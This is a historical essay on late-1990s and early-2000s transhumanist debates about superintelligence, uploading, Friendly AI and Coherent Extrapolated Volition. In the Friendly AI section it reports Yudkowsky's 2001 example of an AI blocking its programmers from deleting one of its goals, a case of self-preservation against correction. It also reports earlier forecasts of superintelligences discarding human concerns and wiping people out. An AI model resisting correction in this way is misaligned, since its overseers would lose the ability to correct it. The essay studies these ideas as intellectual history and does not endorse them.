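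The calculation did not suit den Otter's purposes because he cared only about the first wave of uploads. Counting only that wave shortened the delays to 25 years for the war and 20 for AI, which he thought very hard but feasible. He also noticed that Yudkowsky's dates left five years between nanotechnology and AI, ample time for nanotechnology to destroy civilisation if it was as dangerous as Yudkowsky supposed. Yudkowsky did not dispute the gap. In August he wrote that he was having enough trouble trying to get AI, a 2020 technology, ready before nanotechnology, a 2015 one. He said his chances were "dropping into the 30s" and he did not want a harder race.

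Brown warned that uploading was much harder than most of its supporters realised, and advised starting with neural interfaces and brain implants, which would bring benefits sooner and make uploading a gradual transition. Den Otter accepted this and concluded that if uploading was harder than AI, people should put extra effort into uploading and strongly discourage attempts to build conscious machines.

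Nobody on the list had good grounds for ranking these projects by difficulty. Bryan Moss, another member, imagined a software engineer insisting that simulating a brain would be harder than connecting one to a computer, and a neuroscientist insisting on the opposite. In the same scenario, an AI researcher announced that he had just programmed a brain, but his program only counted the words in a text.

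Max More joined the argument on 28 July. Den Otter had argued that a superintelligence would shed altruism, honour and affection, which he saw as leftovers from "tribal monkey-men" who had to cooperate because they were weak. He said it would then get rid of humans, since each of them might become a competitor. More objected that by the same reasoning adults should keep children ignorant. He thought a richer and better educated Africa would add to the world's output of ideas and goods, and that uploaded humans would likewise give a superintelligence more partners to trade with. He did not want anyone, including himself, to have total control.

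Den Otter replied that More's examples involved beings who need one another. A superintelligence that wanted more thinking done could build more hardware or create another mind. Peers would therefore be useless to it, and harmful once they used up resources or had hostile goals. Yudkowsky did not dispute the first half of this argument. More's case holds only if the partner offers something that the stronger party can't make more easily itself, and More did not say what humans would offer.

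More nevertheless preferred den Otter's strategy. He conceded that some superintelligences might want to wipe people out, so he thought it made sense to face them from a position of strength, and he favoured augmenting humans over building independent AIs. He also gave a personal reason: he had no interest in being superseded, unlike Moravec and, if More had read him right, Yudkowsky. "I want to *become* something better," he wrote.

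### Survival as an end and as a means

Den Otter began his philosophical case with the claim that survival is a prerequisite for everything else. Yudkowsky restated it as "For all goals G: Survival is a subgoal of G" and offered a counterexample. Someone who wants to maximize total human pleasure might reasonably die in a raid on the headquarters of a group that opposes pleasure. He accused den Otter of moving from the claim that survival serves most goals to the claim that it serves all of them, then to treating survival as an end in itself, and then as the only rational end. Those steps do need arguments, because something can be necessary for a goal without being the goal, as fuel is for nearly every car journey.

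On 5 August den Otter tried a different argument. He wrote that people pursue goals because success gives them pleasure, so everyone is ultimately a hedonist. Someone who stays alive can have more pleasure, perhaps without end. If Yudkowsky's AI killed him, den Otter argued, Yudkowsky would have traded that future pleasure for "a brief moment of satisfaction".

Yudkowsky had anticipated this four days earlier. He argued that happiness is what we experience when we achieve a goal, so it works like a gauge, and a person who treats the gauge as the goal might as well tamper with it. He described his own aim as "not 'seeing X' but simply 'X'", so it didn't matter whether he lived to see the result. Den Otter saw no difference between being happy and thinking that you are. Yudkowsky had the better argument on this point, because people can want things they will never enjoy seeing. A parent who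 buys life insurance, for example, wants the children to have the money after the parent dies.

Yudkowsky's positive case was weaker. He claimed that selfishness violates Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, because it gives one observer a special place in the world for no reason. It is unclear why a rule for choosing between explanations should also apply to what people want, and den Otter could reply that his own existence mattered to him without being special to the universe. By the end, den Otter had also given up much of his original claim. He granted that all ultimate goals are arbitrary and defended pleasure and survival as a safe bet until something better was found. On that view, selfishness is permissible but no longer the only rational choice.

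Den Otter and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether it matters who becomes the superintelligence. Den Otter expected to change beyond recognition and did not mind, because he had already changed a great deal since he was two, or five, or twelve. In late July Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, den Otter insisted on being the starting point. If two programs converge to exactly the same final state, he asked, does it matter whether the one labelled "den Otter" or "Bill Gates" was the seed? Den Otter said it did, because his "raw consciousness" demanded continuity. He said he had no connection to Gates and wanted to feel the glory of ascension personally.

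This explains why he accepted only gradual uploading, as in Moravec's imagined surgery, and regarded a brain scan as a copy, useless to the person scanned. Yet after uploading, he planned to test upgrades on copies of himself, running the copies slowly and then deleting them or merging with them. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed, and den Otter suggested removing their free will. This is a grim proposal if copies are people, and it's hard to see what he would gain by merging with one if they have no claim to be him.

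Yudkowsky also had an objection that did not depend on any theory of identity. Den Otter was sure that a superintelligence would discard love and honour as products of evolution, but evolution produced selfishness too. If becoming superintelligent could erase his concern for others, it could also erase his concern for himself. Den Otter replied that selfishness is practical because it keeps its owner alive, but this assumes that the superintelligence would still want to stay alive.

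Yudkowsky was serious about his indifference to survival. In March he had written that he would kill himself to free resources for better uses, if that would not frighten other civilisations away from their own Singularities, and he defended similar positions into August. He also did not side with those who wanted humanity replaced. He called Moravec "only half a fanatic", and said he would oppose anyone who programmed the first AIs to make humans extinct, just as he would oppose anyone who programmed them to preserve humans at all costs. He served an "unspecified that-which-is-right" and left the details to the superintelligences. He later gave up his faith in their goodness, but in 1999 that faith was his reason for not taking humanity's side.

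### Ten percent against one percent

In late July, Yudkowsky compared the odds numerically. He put den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload at one in a billion, based on six places divided among six billion people. He called 1 percent an extremely optimistic figure for that chance, and 10 percent an extremely pessimistic figure for the chance that AIs would be benevolent. From the last two figures, he concluded that working on AI was ten times better, even for den Otter.

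Yudkowsky's real estimate of benevolence was 50 percent, which would make it fifty times better. He chose the figure because he didn't know the odds, not because he had calculated them. He thought alien civilisations had probably produced superintelligences long ago, and he couldn't explain why resource-hungry ones had not already consumed the Earth or why benevolent ones had not sent help. His estimate was 10 percent on some days and 70 percent on others, so he called it a coin flip.

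Den Otter disputed both numbers. He thought the chance of benevolence was much lower than 50 percent if superintelligences acted on reason. He also saw no reason to limit the places to six. If six thousand people uploaded together, and most of the world took no interest, a committed transhumanist would have a far better chance than 1 percent. He put the survival chances of those involved as high as 50 percent, depending on how fast AI and nanotechnology developed. He added that if a machine killed its user nine times out of ten, it made sense to look for another machine. Yudkowsky replied that den Otter had offered him a 1 percent chance that only looked easier to improve, not better odds.

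The comparison is flawed because the two percentages measure different things. The 1 percent is one man's chance of getting a place, while the 10 percent is everyone's chance of decent treatment. Someone who cares about humanity needs to know how the rest of us would fare after a group upload. Den Otter claimed that everyone's chance would be better than 10 percent, because altruists among the uploads would protect those left behind. He added that if uploading changed their personalities beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than under an AI. Yudkowsky thought that kind of change much more likely. He also thought an AI would be safer to enlarge, because human brains had not evolved to survive changes to their architecture and an upload might go insane. Den Otter answered that an AI would be a flawed human creation too, with bugs that might grow into something disastrous as it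 rewrote itself.

If uploads and AIs were equally likely to be kind, the choice depended on how dangerous it was to wait. Yudkowsky thought war with nanotechnology was nearly inevitable given enough time. He argued that only two countries had enough nuclear weapons to damage the planet, that they had built them slowly, and that each could retaliate. With nanotechnology, a single person in a laboratory might build a full arsenal from nothing in hours, and the weapons could copy themselves. Den Otter pointed to more than fifty years without nuclear war. He expected people to escape into space, hide in bunkers in places like Australia, or fight hostile nanomachines with defensive ones. He thought many would die, but that a malevolent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky, who had already argued on the list that such defences would fail, saw little difference between vaporising the Earth and burning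 it to charcoal, and thought an AI could at least have a conscience.

Neither man gave a yearly risk of war, but the case for waiting for uploads depends heavily on it. In a made-up example, nanotechnology arrives in 2015, each year afterwards carries a 5 percent chance of a war that kills everyone, and AIs and uploads each have a 50 percent chance of treating people well. AI in 2020 would then give humanity a 39 percent chance of a good outcome, while uploading in 2040 would give 14 percent, or 28 percent if uploads were certain to be kind. If the yearly risk were 0.1 percent, the chances would be 49.8 percent with AI and 48.8 percent with uploading, and uploads would need only slightly more than a 51 percent chance of being kind to make the wait worthwhile.

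The two men also disagreed about what an extra decade is worth. Den Otter said that ten more years of life mattered if death was the likely outcome. Yudkowsky calculated that humanity had lived about five trillion person-years, so ten more years for six billion people would add about 1 percent, a minor fluctuation. Den Otter accepted the arithmetic but replied that a decade matters to the person who gets it.

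### Swapping the forecasts

Yudkowsky's forecasts gave even people who rejected his values a reason to favor fast AI. "It's not my job to care whether or not humanity survives," he wrote on 1 August, but he did consider it his job to know whether he was rationally opposed to people who wanted it to survive. He concluded that he wasn't, because he thought AI was "humanity's best chance for survival" even if that chance was only 10 percent.

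The table compares three aims under each man's forecasts. Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone unless AI came first, and that uploading would arrive decades too late. Den Otter predicted that people could survive nanotechnology, that uploading would be possible by about 2020, and that most AIs would be hostile.

| What the person wants | On Yudkowsky's forecasts | On den Otter's forecasts |
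|---|---|---|
| To survive personally | Build AI fast | Hold AI back and upload first |
| Humanity to survive | Build AI fast | Hold AI back and upload first |
| To serve whatever is objectively right | Build AI fast | Back whichever route is quicker, and delay neither |

Den Otter's earlier statements support the first row. In July he had allowed for AI as a last resort, once the world was "going to hell in a handbasket". If he had accepted Yudkowsky's forecasts, in which the world had nearly reached that point, he would have had to support the project he was trying to stop. His remaining difficulty would have been that he hated to depend on another being's mercy.

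Yudkowsky wrote on 1 August that, leaving aside his own efforts, he foresaw nanotechnology war, then AI, then uploading. He was pushing AI because it was the first desirable item in that sequence. "If it was the other way around I'd be a big uploading fan", he wrote, and AI would be no more than a toy to him. Even then, he would not have adopted all of den Otter's plan, because he objected to slowing anyone down and didn't care who went first. He told den Otter that "my success counts as your failure but your success counts as my success".

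The two men therefore responded to different forecasts. Yudkowsky would have switched from AI to uploading if he had expected the technologies to arrive in a different order, but not if he had thought AI more likely to kill people, because he was prepared to accept a superintelligence's decision to do so. For den Otter, the odds that AI would kill people were the main issue.

Den Otter found a serious inconsistency in Yudkowsky's dates. Yudkowsky expected almost everything Eric Drexler had predicted for nanotechnology to arrive within a year of the first assembler, a machine that builds with atoms. On 5 August, den Otter asked why uploading would then take another 25 years, arguing that if nanotechnology was that powerful, uploading should be possible by 2020, about when Yudkowsky expected AI. Den Otter also checked Yudkowsky's source, an article by the nanotechnology theorist Ralph Merkle.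 Yudkowsky had been citing an estimate of one person uploaded in 2040, at the cost of a Manhattan Project, but den Otter couldn't find that figure in the article. Merkle hadn't taken nanotechnology into account, and had concluded only that conventional technology could map the structure of a brain for about a billion dollars within ten to twenty years.

Uploading in 2020 would have removed most of AI's lead, but nanotechnology weapons would still have come before uploading, because uploading of this kind needs advanced nanotechnology. In January 2000 Yudkowsky pointed out that AI could run on Blue Gene, a conventional supercomputer that IBM was building. AI could therefore arrive before the weapons. To overturn the survival argument for AI, den Otter also had to show that people could survive the weapons, and his only answer was bunkers and spaceships.

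By then den Otter had moved closer to Yudkowsky on the odds of human extinction, writing that without hard data people had to assume a 50 percent chance that AIs would cause it. Yudkowsky replied that this was good enough for him, but den Otter complained that even if humans survived, they would be a second-rate life form on a planet they no longer controlled. He still disagreed with Yudkowsky about nanotechnology, so his values alone may not explain why he rejected those odds, but his complaint would apply however well the machines treated people.

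Two months later, in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that the earlier discussion had stopped "for no particular reason" and tried to reopen it with an offer. He argued that if a superintelligence's goals did not converge on a single objective truth, its builders could give it starting instructions. He proposed a "Sysop Mind" that would let den Otter upload and upgrade but stop him from harming anyone else, and argued that this would serve den Otter's goals better than a race he was almost sure to lose. Yudkowsky had spent the previous summer calling such starting goals unnecessary and unstable.

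### How the forecasts turned out

The war that Yudkowsky expected before 2015 did not happen, and nobody has yet built the general-purpose assembler that would have made it possible. His optimistic date for a seed AI, 2006, and his realistic one, 2020, both passed without a superintelligence. In March 2000 he called a seed AI with Sysop instructions a realistic possibility by 2015, and that date passed without a superintelligence too. Den Otter's prediction of uploading by 2020 also failed, although he had made it conditional on nanotechnology being as powerful as Yudkowsky assumed. Yudkowsky's dates of 2040 for the first upload and 2060 for everybody else are still open. He seems to have been right to put AI before uploading, since AI has come a long way and nobody has uploaded a person.

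The absence of a nanotechnology war most weakens Yudkowsky's case, because he thought such a war would make delay fatal. People could have worked on AI more slowly after 1999 without nanotechnology killing them. But they could not have uploaded themselves in that time, as den Otter hoped, and anyone who died in the meantime lost the chance of survival that both men were arguing about. Den Otter's belief that people could survive a nanotechnology war remains untested.

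## How Friendly AI replaced serving the Singularity, 2000 to 2004

In the summer of 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived. In May 2004 he put the defence of humans first among the motives for his latest AI design. He changed his mind in stages, and the early ones can be dated more precisely from his messages at the time than from his later recollections.

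### Two descriptions of the founding aim

On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that its original goal had been "to try to accelerate to smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible". The founders had assumed that a mind more intelligent than humans would also be more moral. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky found this assumption completely wrong when he first looked into the problem, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. However, the institute's early tax forms list a different mission, to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

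Both descriptions could be true of people who wanted AI soon and thought they could make it friendly without much delay, which was roughly Yudkowsky's position. The protective instructions he had offered den Otter six months before the founding were only a fallback, but by the autumn they had become the main plan.

### Where an AI's goals come from

In September 2000 the Extropians discussed "Why would AI want to be friendly?" A member called Zero Powers expected the programmers' instructions to stop mattering once an AI became sentient. Zero Powers thought it might read Ayn Rand, ask whether it was fair for ignorant humans to give it orders, and start looking after itself. On 5 September a member called xgl answered that self-interest is a product of evolution and that an AI need not have it. As xgl understood it, Yudkowsky's design began with the meaning of life or, crudely, "do the right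 thing".

That was a fair summary of Yudkowsky's position in 1999, but two days later he gave a different one. Jon Reeves had asked why an AI would want to be unfriendly, since exterminating billions of people would take a lot of time and energy. Yudkowsky agreed that it would have no such motive, but said the danger was that it would see no particular difference between people and other matter, and would "use us for spare parts". Reeves had also suggested that an AI would value diversity, as most thinking beings do. Yudkowsky asked how that goal would get into an arbitrary piece of source code. He wrote that a goal of being friendly to humans would be there because "the programming team put it there."

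His own 1996 argument fails on the same question, because he could no longer explain how a superhuman mind's ethics would get into the code.

Later that month Eugene Leitl argued that the first self-improving AI would wipe out its competitors and then diversify into many kinds, as successful species do. Yudkowsky asked what goal that would serve. It would not serve friendliness, survival or happiness, so he thought it plausible only for an AI with an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at its own expense. Natural selection could produce that drive without a programmer, but only among competing AIs, and Leitl had just said that the first AI would eliminate its competitors.

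In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, another list member, brought up Yudkowsky's older statements and wrote that, in Yudkowsky's view, humanity's ultimate fate was "of no consequence" as long as people survived long enough to create a superintelligence. Dale Johnstone objected that "humanity" must have meant human-ness rather than the people then alive. Yudkowsky thanked Johnstone for putting it perfectly. He said he had believed three things since the day he first heard the word "Singularity": that one of the main moral reasons for it was to stop the 150,000 deaths on Earth every day, that there was no conflict of interest between humanity and the Singularity, and that people should get rid of any part of human-ness that turned out to be a bad idea.

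The older messages support Fehlinger. In September 1998, Yudkowsky said he was willing to accept the death of the whole human race, a much greater loss than that of some human qualities. He may have cared about the daily deaths throughout, but he had not always ruled out a conflict of interest.

His list of the views he had changed fits the other evidence better. He now thought that individuals would be able to opt out of the Singularity and that making a superintelligence friendly could take additional effort, both of which he had previously denied. He had also brought his predicted date forward from 2025 to 2008, which left seventeen fewer years to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly.

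### The 2001 design: goals as correctable guesses

Yudkowsky had started writing about the problem in September 2000, intending a small supplement to his technical paper *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced a draft on 18 April that was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. He released the finished version in June.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) showed why an AI might resist correction even if it had no pride or malice. Suppose it has three ultimate goals, and a programmer tries to delete the third. The AI's future self will pursue all three goals if it blocks the change, but only two if it doesn't. Blocking the change better serves the goals it has now, so it stops the programmer.

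His remedy was to make the AI uncertain about what its goals should be. It would treat "Friendliness" as something outside itself, and the goals in its memory as the best description of Friendliness so far. He compared this with two simpler designs. An AI that tries to satisfy whatever its concept of Friendliness contains can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier. An AI that tries to satisfy a fixed description will not cheat in this way, but it will also reject improvements. An AI that aims at an outside standard has no reason to reject improvements, and no reason to cheat, since changing its description would not change the standard.

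The AI would then treat what its programmers say as evidence. In Yudkowsky's worked example, the AI is 90 percent sure that an action is Friendly and has a rough idea of how its programmers behave. He divided 100,000 imagined worlds according to those estimates.

| | Programmer says "Friendly" | Programmer says "unFriendly" | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
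| The action is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmer approves, only the worlds in the first column remain possible, and the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly rises to 72,000 out of 72,100, or 99.86 percent. If the programmer objects, the probability that the action is unFriendly rises from 10 percent to 99.90 percent. If the programmer says nothing, the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly rises to 95.24 percent, because these programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions than on good ones.

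Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep listening. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 percent chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description usually doesn't affect the AI's choice, because it lowers every option's chance of being Friendly equally. It does matter when an option would cut the AI off from further information, because the AI could then no longer learn what the description got wrong.

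This reasoning is ultimately circular, since a young AI believes its programmers partly because they have told it they are reliable. Yudkowsky accepted that no design could remove the circularity, but he thought it limited the AI's trust and was not a fatal flaw. If the AI had an independent reason to doubt the programmers, they could not remove that doubt by typing statements about their own honesty.

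An AI's willingness to accept corrections is also not enough if they come too late. In one of his imagined conversations, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer protests, the AI agrees to revise its goals, but it has already transformed the Midwest. In a later version, the AI asks first because it has worked out that a ten-second delay does much less harm than a mistake of that size.

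The programmers might also share an error that none of them could see. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to study how people arrive at their moral views, and to regard its own code as the work of fallible people. It could then correct mistakes they would have avoided with better reasoning, including any in the theory of Friendliness in his book.

To keep the programmers' personal opinions out of the AI's morality, he divided human nature into three layers. The lowest contains the complex traits that nearly everyone shares, the next contains abilities and strengths of emotion that vary along a bell curve, and the top contains individual beliefs and personality. The AI was to base its morality on the lower two. He imagined adding up all of humanity's wishes. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, since each favours a different person, while altruistic wishes would reinforce one another like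 the light waves in a laser. If 95 percent of people think an equal split of the solar system is fair, and each of the others thinks it fairer to own all of it, the others have no effect on the outcome.

Wishes cancel out when people each want everything for themselves. This works less well for loyalty to a nation or a religion, because hundreds of millions of people can share that loyalty, and their similar wishes would not cancel out.

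Yudkowsky still expected the AI to become a Sysop, an operating system for the whole solar system. He argued that if many superintelligences each ran a separate community, sooner or later one would be hostile. And if a community had perfect defences, its rulers could torture the minds inside it and nobody could rescue them. He thought a single underlying system could prevent both. It would let every living person either upload, with a six-billionth share of the solar system, or stay on Earth. It would also stop anybody from abusing a newly created mind, even an AI on a home computer. But he insisted that the programmers should not decide any of this, and that a Friendly AI should reject the whole arrangement if the facts turned out to be against it.

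He regarded this AI as a mind, not a mere instrument. It would be at least as philosophically sophisticated as any human who ever lived, and he gave Martin Luther King as an example. It would want to be Friendly for its own reasons and could refuse its programmers' requests. At the end of the book he called it "a messenger to send on ahead to find humanity's destiny".

He also still considered objective morality one possibility among several. He had based all his choices on it for a year or two. According to a footnote, he was "forced" out of that position when he realised that even if an objective morality existed, a mind might need some starting content to find it. The builders would then have to supply that content, whatever the truth about morality.

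He still did not want to slow down. He expected a serious AI project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He also argued that waiting would make things worse, because faster computers make AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier. He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI would be shortly after computers became powerful enough to run one.

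### Deciding to stop, 2002 to 2003

Yudkowsky later decided that in 2001 he had noticed the danger without really believing in it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an autobiographical essay from 2008, he wrote that this changed in late 2002, when he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997. He realized that, to the extent the proposal made sense at all, the AI would have killed him and everyone else.

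He described earlier stages when he had still assumed something was safe. As a child he thought that the future was indestructible. Later he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but still believed that if humanity survived, the Singularity would happen and would be too intelligent to go wrong. When he took up Friendly AI, he admitted that the Singularity could go wrong, but "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure". He had defended his plans by comparing them with those of his rivals. He now saw that even the best project could kill everyone, so being the best was no reason to go ahead.

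As a result, he stopped planning to write code and began telling people that he didn't know how to do it yet. He recalled that this was hard to say, because AI researchers and their audiences gave credit to people who had a program running, or who at least claimed to need only the money. He still did not switch to a different technology. In a message of 9 December 2002, which a commenter on the essay quoted, he wrote that he would like to see research organisations work on human intelligence enhancement, and that he would offer them all his ideas if somebody provided at least $100 million a year. He said that nobody was paying enough attention to do that, and that computers kept getting faster.

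Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important, and would take so long that somebody else would build AI first. Yudkowsky (2008) replied that Friendliness was not a separate module, and that research on it was AI research that ruled out unstable designs. He also said that he could not see what the problem required until he stopped thinking about his rivals and the time pressure. His reply doesn't resolve Legg's concern about the race, since one project's caution protects nobody if a careless project finishes first. But it does give a reason not to hurry, because hurrying would have made Yudkowsky's project careless too.

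The essay was written six years after the sudden revelation it describes, so its neat timing deserves some caution. A message from December 2004 supports the general direction of the change. In it, Yudkowsky told an SL4 member that he missed the days when he thought he could just throw clever-looking algorithms at the problem. He now believed that he could use only algorithms he understood, and that this made Friendly AI harder to build than AI.

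MIRI's date of about 2003 fits this decision, but the reason it gives, that Yudkowsky had stopped believing that intelligence leads to morality, fits 2000 better. For about two years in between, as SIAI's leading researcher, he believed that friendliness would take deliberate work but still intended to build the AI as soon as he could.

### The 2004 design: what humanity would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a new answer to what a Friendly AI should do. Yudkowsky introduced it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and gives Fred box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

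The AI would apply this idea to everyone alive. It would model each person's mind and estimate what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster and better, and were more like the person they wished to be. It would also account for how people influence one another as they grow up together. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says Steve is dangerous, but his real reason is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he would be horrified by the plan once his hatred had faded, the AI would not count the murder as part of his volition.

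The AI would then look for wishes that these billions of estimates had in common. It would give a wish less weight if the person's future opinion was hard to predict, or if the wish contradicted itself or would be hard to explain to the person as they are today. A strong and consistent wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent.

The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. For example, if our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should perhaps stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to combine, the AI was supposed to fail visibly and safely instead of guessing.

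If the AI did find agreement, it would act on that agreement, and people might first agree to replace the system. Yudkowsky called his proposal an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for asking humanity what it would prefer instead. Two days after writing the rules for weighing wishes, he decided that they might make the system too hard to change, because people who had to compromise on everything could not easily agree to stop compromising. He left the rules in the paper, added his objection, and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

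In the 2001 design, the AI is a separate mind that tries to meet an external standard. Yudkowsky dropped that idea too, telling SL4 in June 2004 that the collective volition was "not an external thing that an independent FAI [Friendly AI] tries to satisfy". The volition itself would determine what the AI's code should be.

He worried that people would enjoy arguing about what humanity would want and neglect the technical work, which he considered far more urgent. He therefore began charging SL4 members for such speculation. A $10 donation to SIAI bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought a pass that lasted until the Singularity.

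### Programmers, living people and other minds

Yudkowsky did not want either design to favour its builders. In 2004 he tested this by imagining what he would say to al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake. Neither side would want the other to write its present beliefs into the superintelligence, but each could accept a rule that told the other to consult all of humanity and correct for ignorance. He concluded that he should follow the same rule.

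The programmers would still choose the starting definition of what a person wants, and he admitted this choice could have a huge effect on the future. Once the AI was running, they could stop it but not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. After a no, they could try another definition of what humanity wants, though he thought they should have only about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes would give them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three).

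Michael Wilson, a member of SL4, doubted that the programmers could stay so far out of it. In October 2004 he predicted that the AI would need many trial runs and a lot of feedback from its programmers, who would unavoidably see some of the possible futures. He also called the attitude of creating a Singularity just to see what happens "deprecated", a programmer's word for something people should no longer use. Yudkowsky's own plan had reflected a similar attitude five years earlier.

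All living people would have a say, but no guaranteed rights. Christian Rovner, who questioned Yudkowsky about the paper, was uneasy that a majority could coerce a minority. Yudkowsky confirmed that it could. If 80 percent of humanity remained selfish even after growing wiser, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent, or to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He refused to rule this out in advance. An AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people, he argued, so a programmer who wrote in a list of rights would be imposing one person's views on everyone. He expected that he would get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten.

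He had a better argument against starting with a separate AI for each person's wishes. Humanity could decide together to let everyone go their own way, but once people had done so, they could not jointly reverse it. This explains why a cautious designer would begin with a collective decision, though it offers little comfort to anyone who is outvoted.

The outcome therefore depends on whether people would become kinder and agree more as they learned more. Yudkowsky expected some disagreements to disappear because they rest on factual mistakes. He expected others to disappear because hatreds oppose each other and cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. He thought it unlikely that most people had no desire to be better, but he said his evidence for this was intuition, which he called "worthless reasoning".

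Minds other than living humans have a weaker position in the 2004 design than in the 2001 one. The Sysop of 2001 would have protected newly created minds from abuse. In the 2004 design, their protection depends on what living humans would want, as does any decision to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. The AI would not directly consult future people, who might outnumber the living by trillions to one, but it would try to predict what they would regret.

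The AI had no vote either. Yudkowsky now thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" described it more accurately than "Artificial Intelligence". He was more worried that its models of people might be detailed enough to be people themselves, and he accepted that forbidding such models could make its predictions less accurate.

Wilson saw a practical advantage in leaving such matters open. A builder following the 2001 design would have to specify exactly what makes a mind matter morally, which might be impossible. Under the 2004 design, the builder could start with a working definition and let humanity improve it.

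Samantha Atkins, another SL4 member, asked why humanity should not improve itself instead of accepting an alien gift. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers and SIAI's donors were human, so humanity would be solving its own problems, and that the AI would give people time to grow up. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had a rival design, thought the new theory was an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken". But in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) complained that it still gave too little attention to politics before the Singularity. Yudkowsky's rule about the al-Qaeda programmers shows the difficulty, because it guides well-meaning builders but does nothing about builders who want the world for themselves.

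### The grief explanation

The main changes that turned Yudkowsky from the Singularity to human survival came before his younger brother died in 2004, although a popular explanation attributes the turn to grief over that death. Yudkowsky was proposing protective instructions for a superintelligence by January 2000, expected programmers to supply its goals by that September, and stopped planning to write code in late 2002. The paper on extrapolated volition is from May 2004, but its central idea was already in the 2001 book, where the AI was meant to look past its programmers to what all humans have in common. Yudkowsky wrote in the paper that he could see the foundations of the new model in his younger self.

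Grief is also a poor explanation for Yudkowsky's decision to wait, because someone who cannot bear people dying has a reason to hurry. He was citing the 150,000 daily deaths when he expected a Singularity by 2008. He decided to wait in late 2002 because he had concluded that an AI built too early would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky's own explanations for changing his mind are about mistakes in reasoning. In the 2004 paper, he wrote that he had made a huge philosophical blunder about morality at sixteen and did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty, which means 1999 or 2000. In the SL4 message of 29 December 2004, he traced his old faith in superintelligences to boyhood arguments with his parents and others, who kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, became used to arguing against it, and carried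 the habit over to AI, where he was wrong. In the 2008 essay, he blamed his upbringing as an enthusiast for technology. These are all his own accounts, and people don't always know why they changed their minds, but the accounts are consistent with the messages he wrote while his views were changing.

His opinion of death hardly changed. In 2001 he wrote that he had never heard a good argument that pain and death were good. In May 2004 he described ageing and dying as one of the background rules of the present world, and called it "the diametric opposite of what I would prefer". In the December message he was concerned with the whole species, and wrote that what mattered was "the survival of humane life".

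He did not write a ban on death into either design. In 2001 he wanted the AI to be able to cope with a discovery that death had some moral value, though he thought this unlikely. In 2004 he left the rules of the new world, including whether people would still age and die, to what humanity would want.

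## Regulation, human enhancement and keeping people in charge, 2001 to 2006

Yudkowsky's plan relied on a few programmers at SIAI giving a superintelligence the right start. Some people who feared AI as much as he did thought this was a bad plan. They wanted governments to stop or supervise the work, or wanted people to become more intelligent first. Others hoped to use a superintelligence without letting it act on its own.

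### Relinquishment and the Proactionary Principle

The best-known call to stop came from outside the mailing lists. In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. A nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large organisation, but a small group with the right knowledge might release a self-copying germ or machine. Joy concluded that people should give up the most dangerous research, and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He called this relinquishment. He cited biological weapons as a precedent, since the United States renounced them in 1969 and an international treaty banned them a few years later. He wanted similar agreements, with inspections, and an ethical oath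 for scientists and engineers.

Joy also rejected the near-immortality that attracted many Extropians. He thought it was a poor choice of utopia, and he doubted that people who moved their minds into machines would still be themselves, or even human. He therefore had much less to give up than they did if the technology was stopped.

Yudkowsky also feared nanotechnology, but in *The Plan to Singularity* he treated its arrival as a deadline for finishing an AI. He had little faith in bans. Years later, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told the science journalist John Horgan that he didn't see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers.

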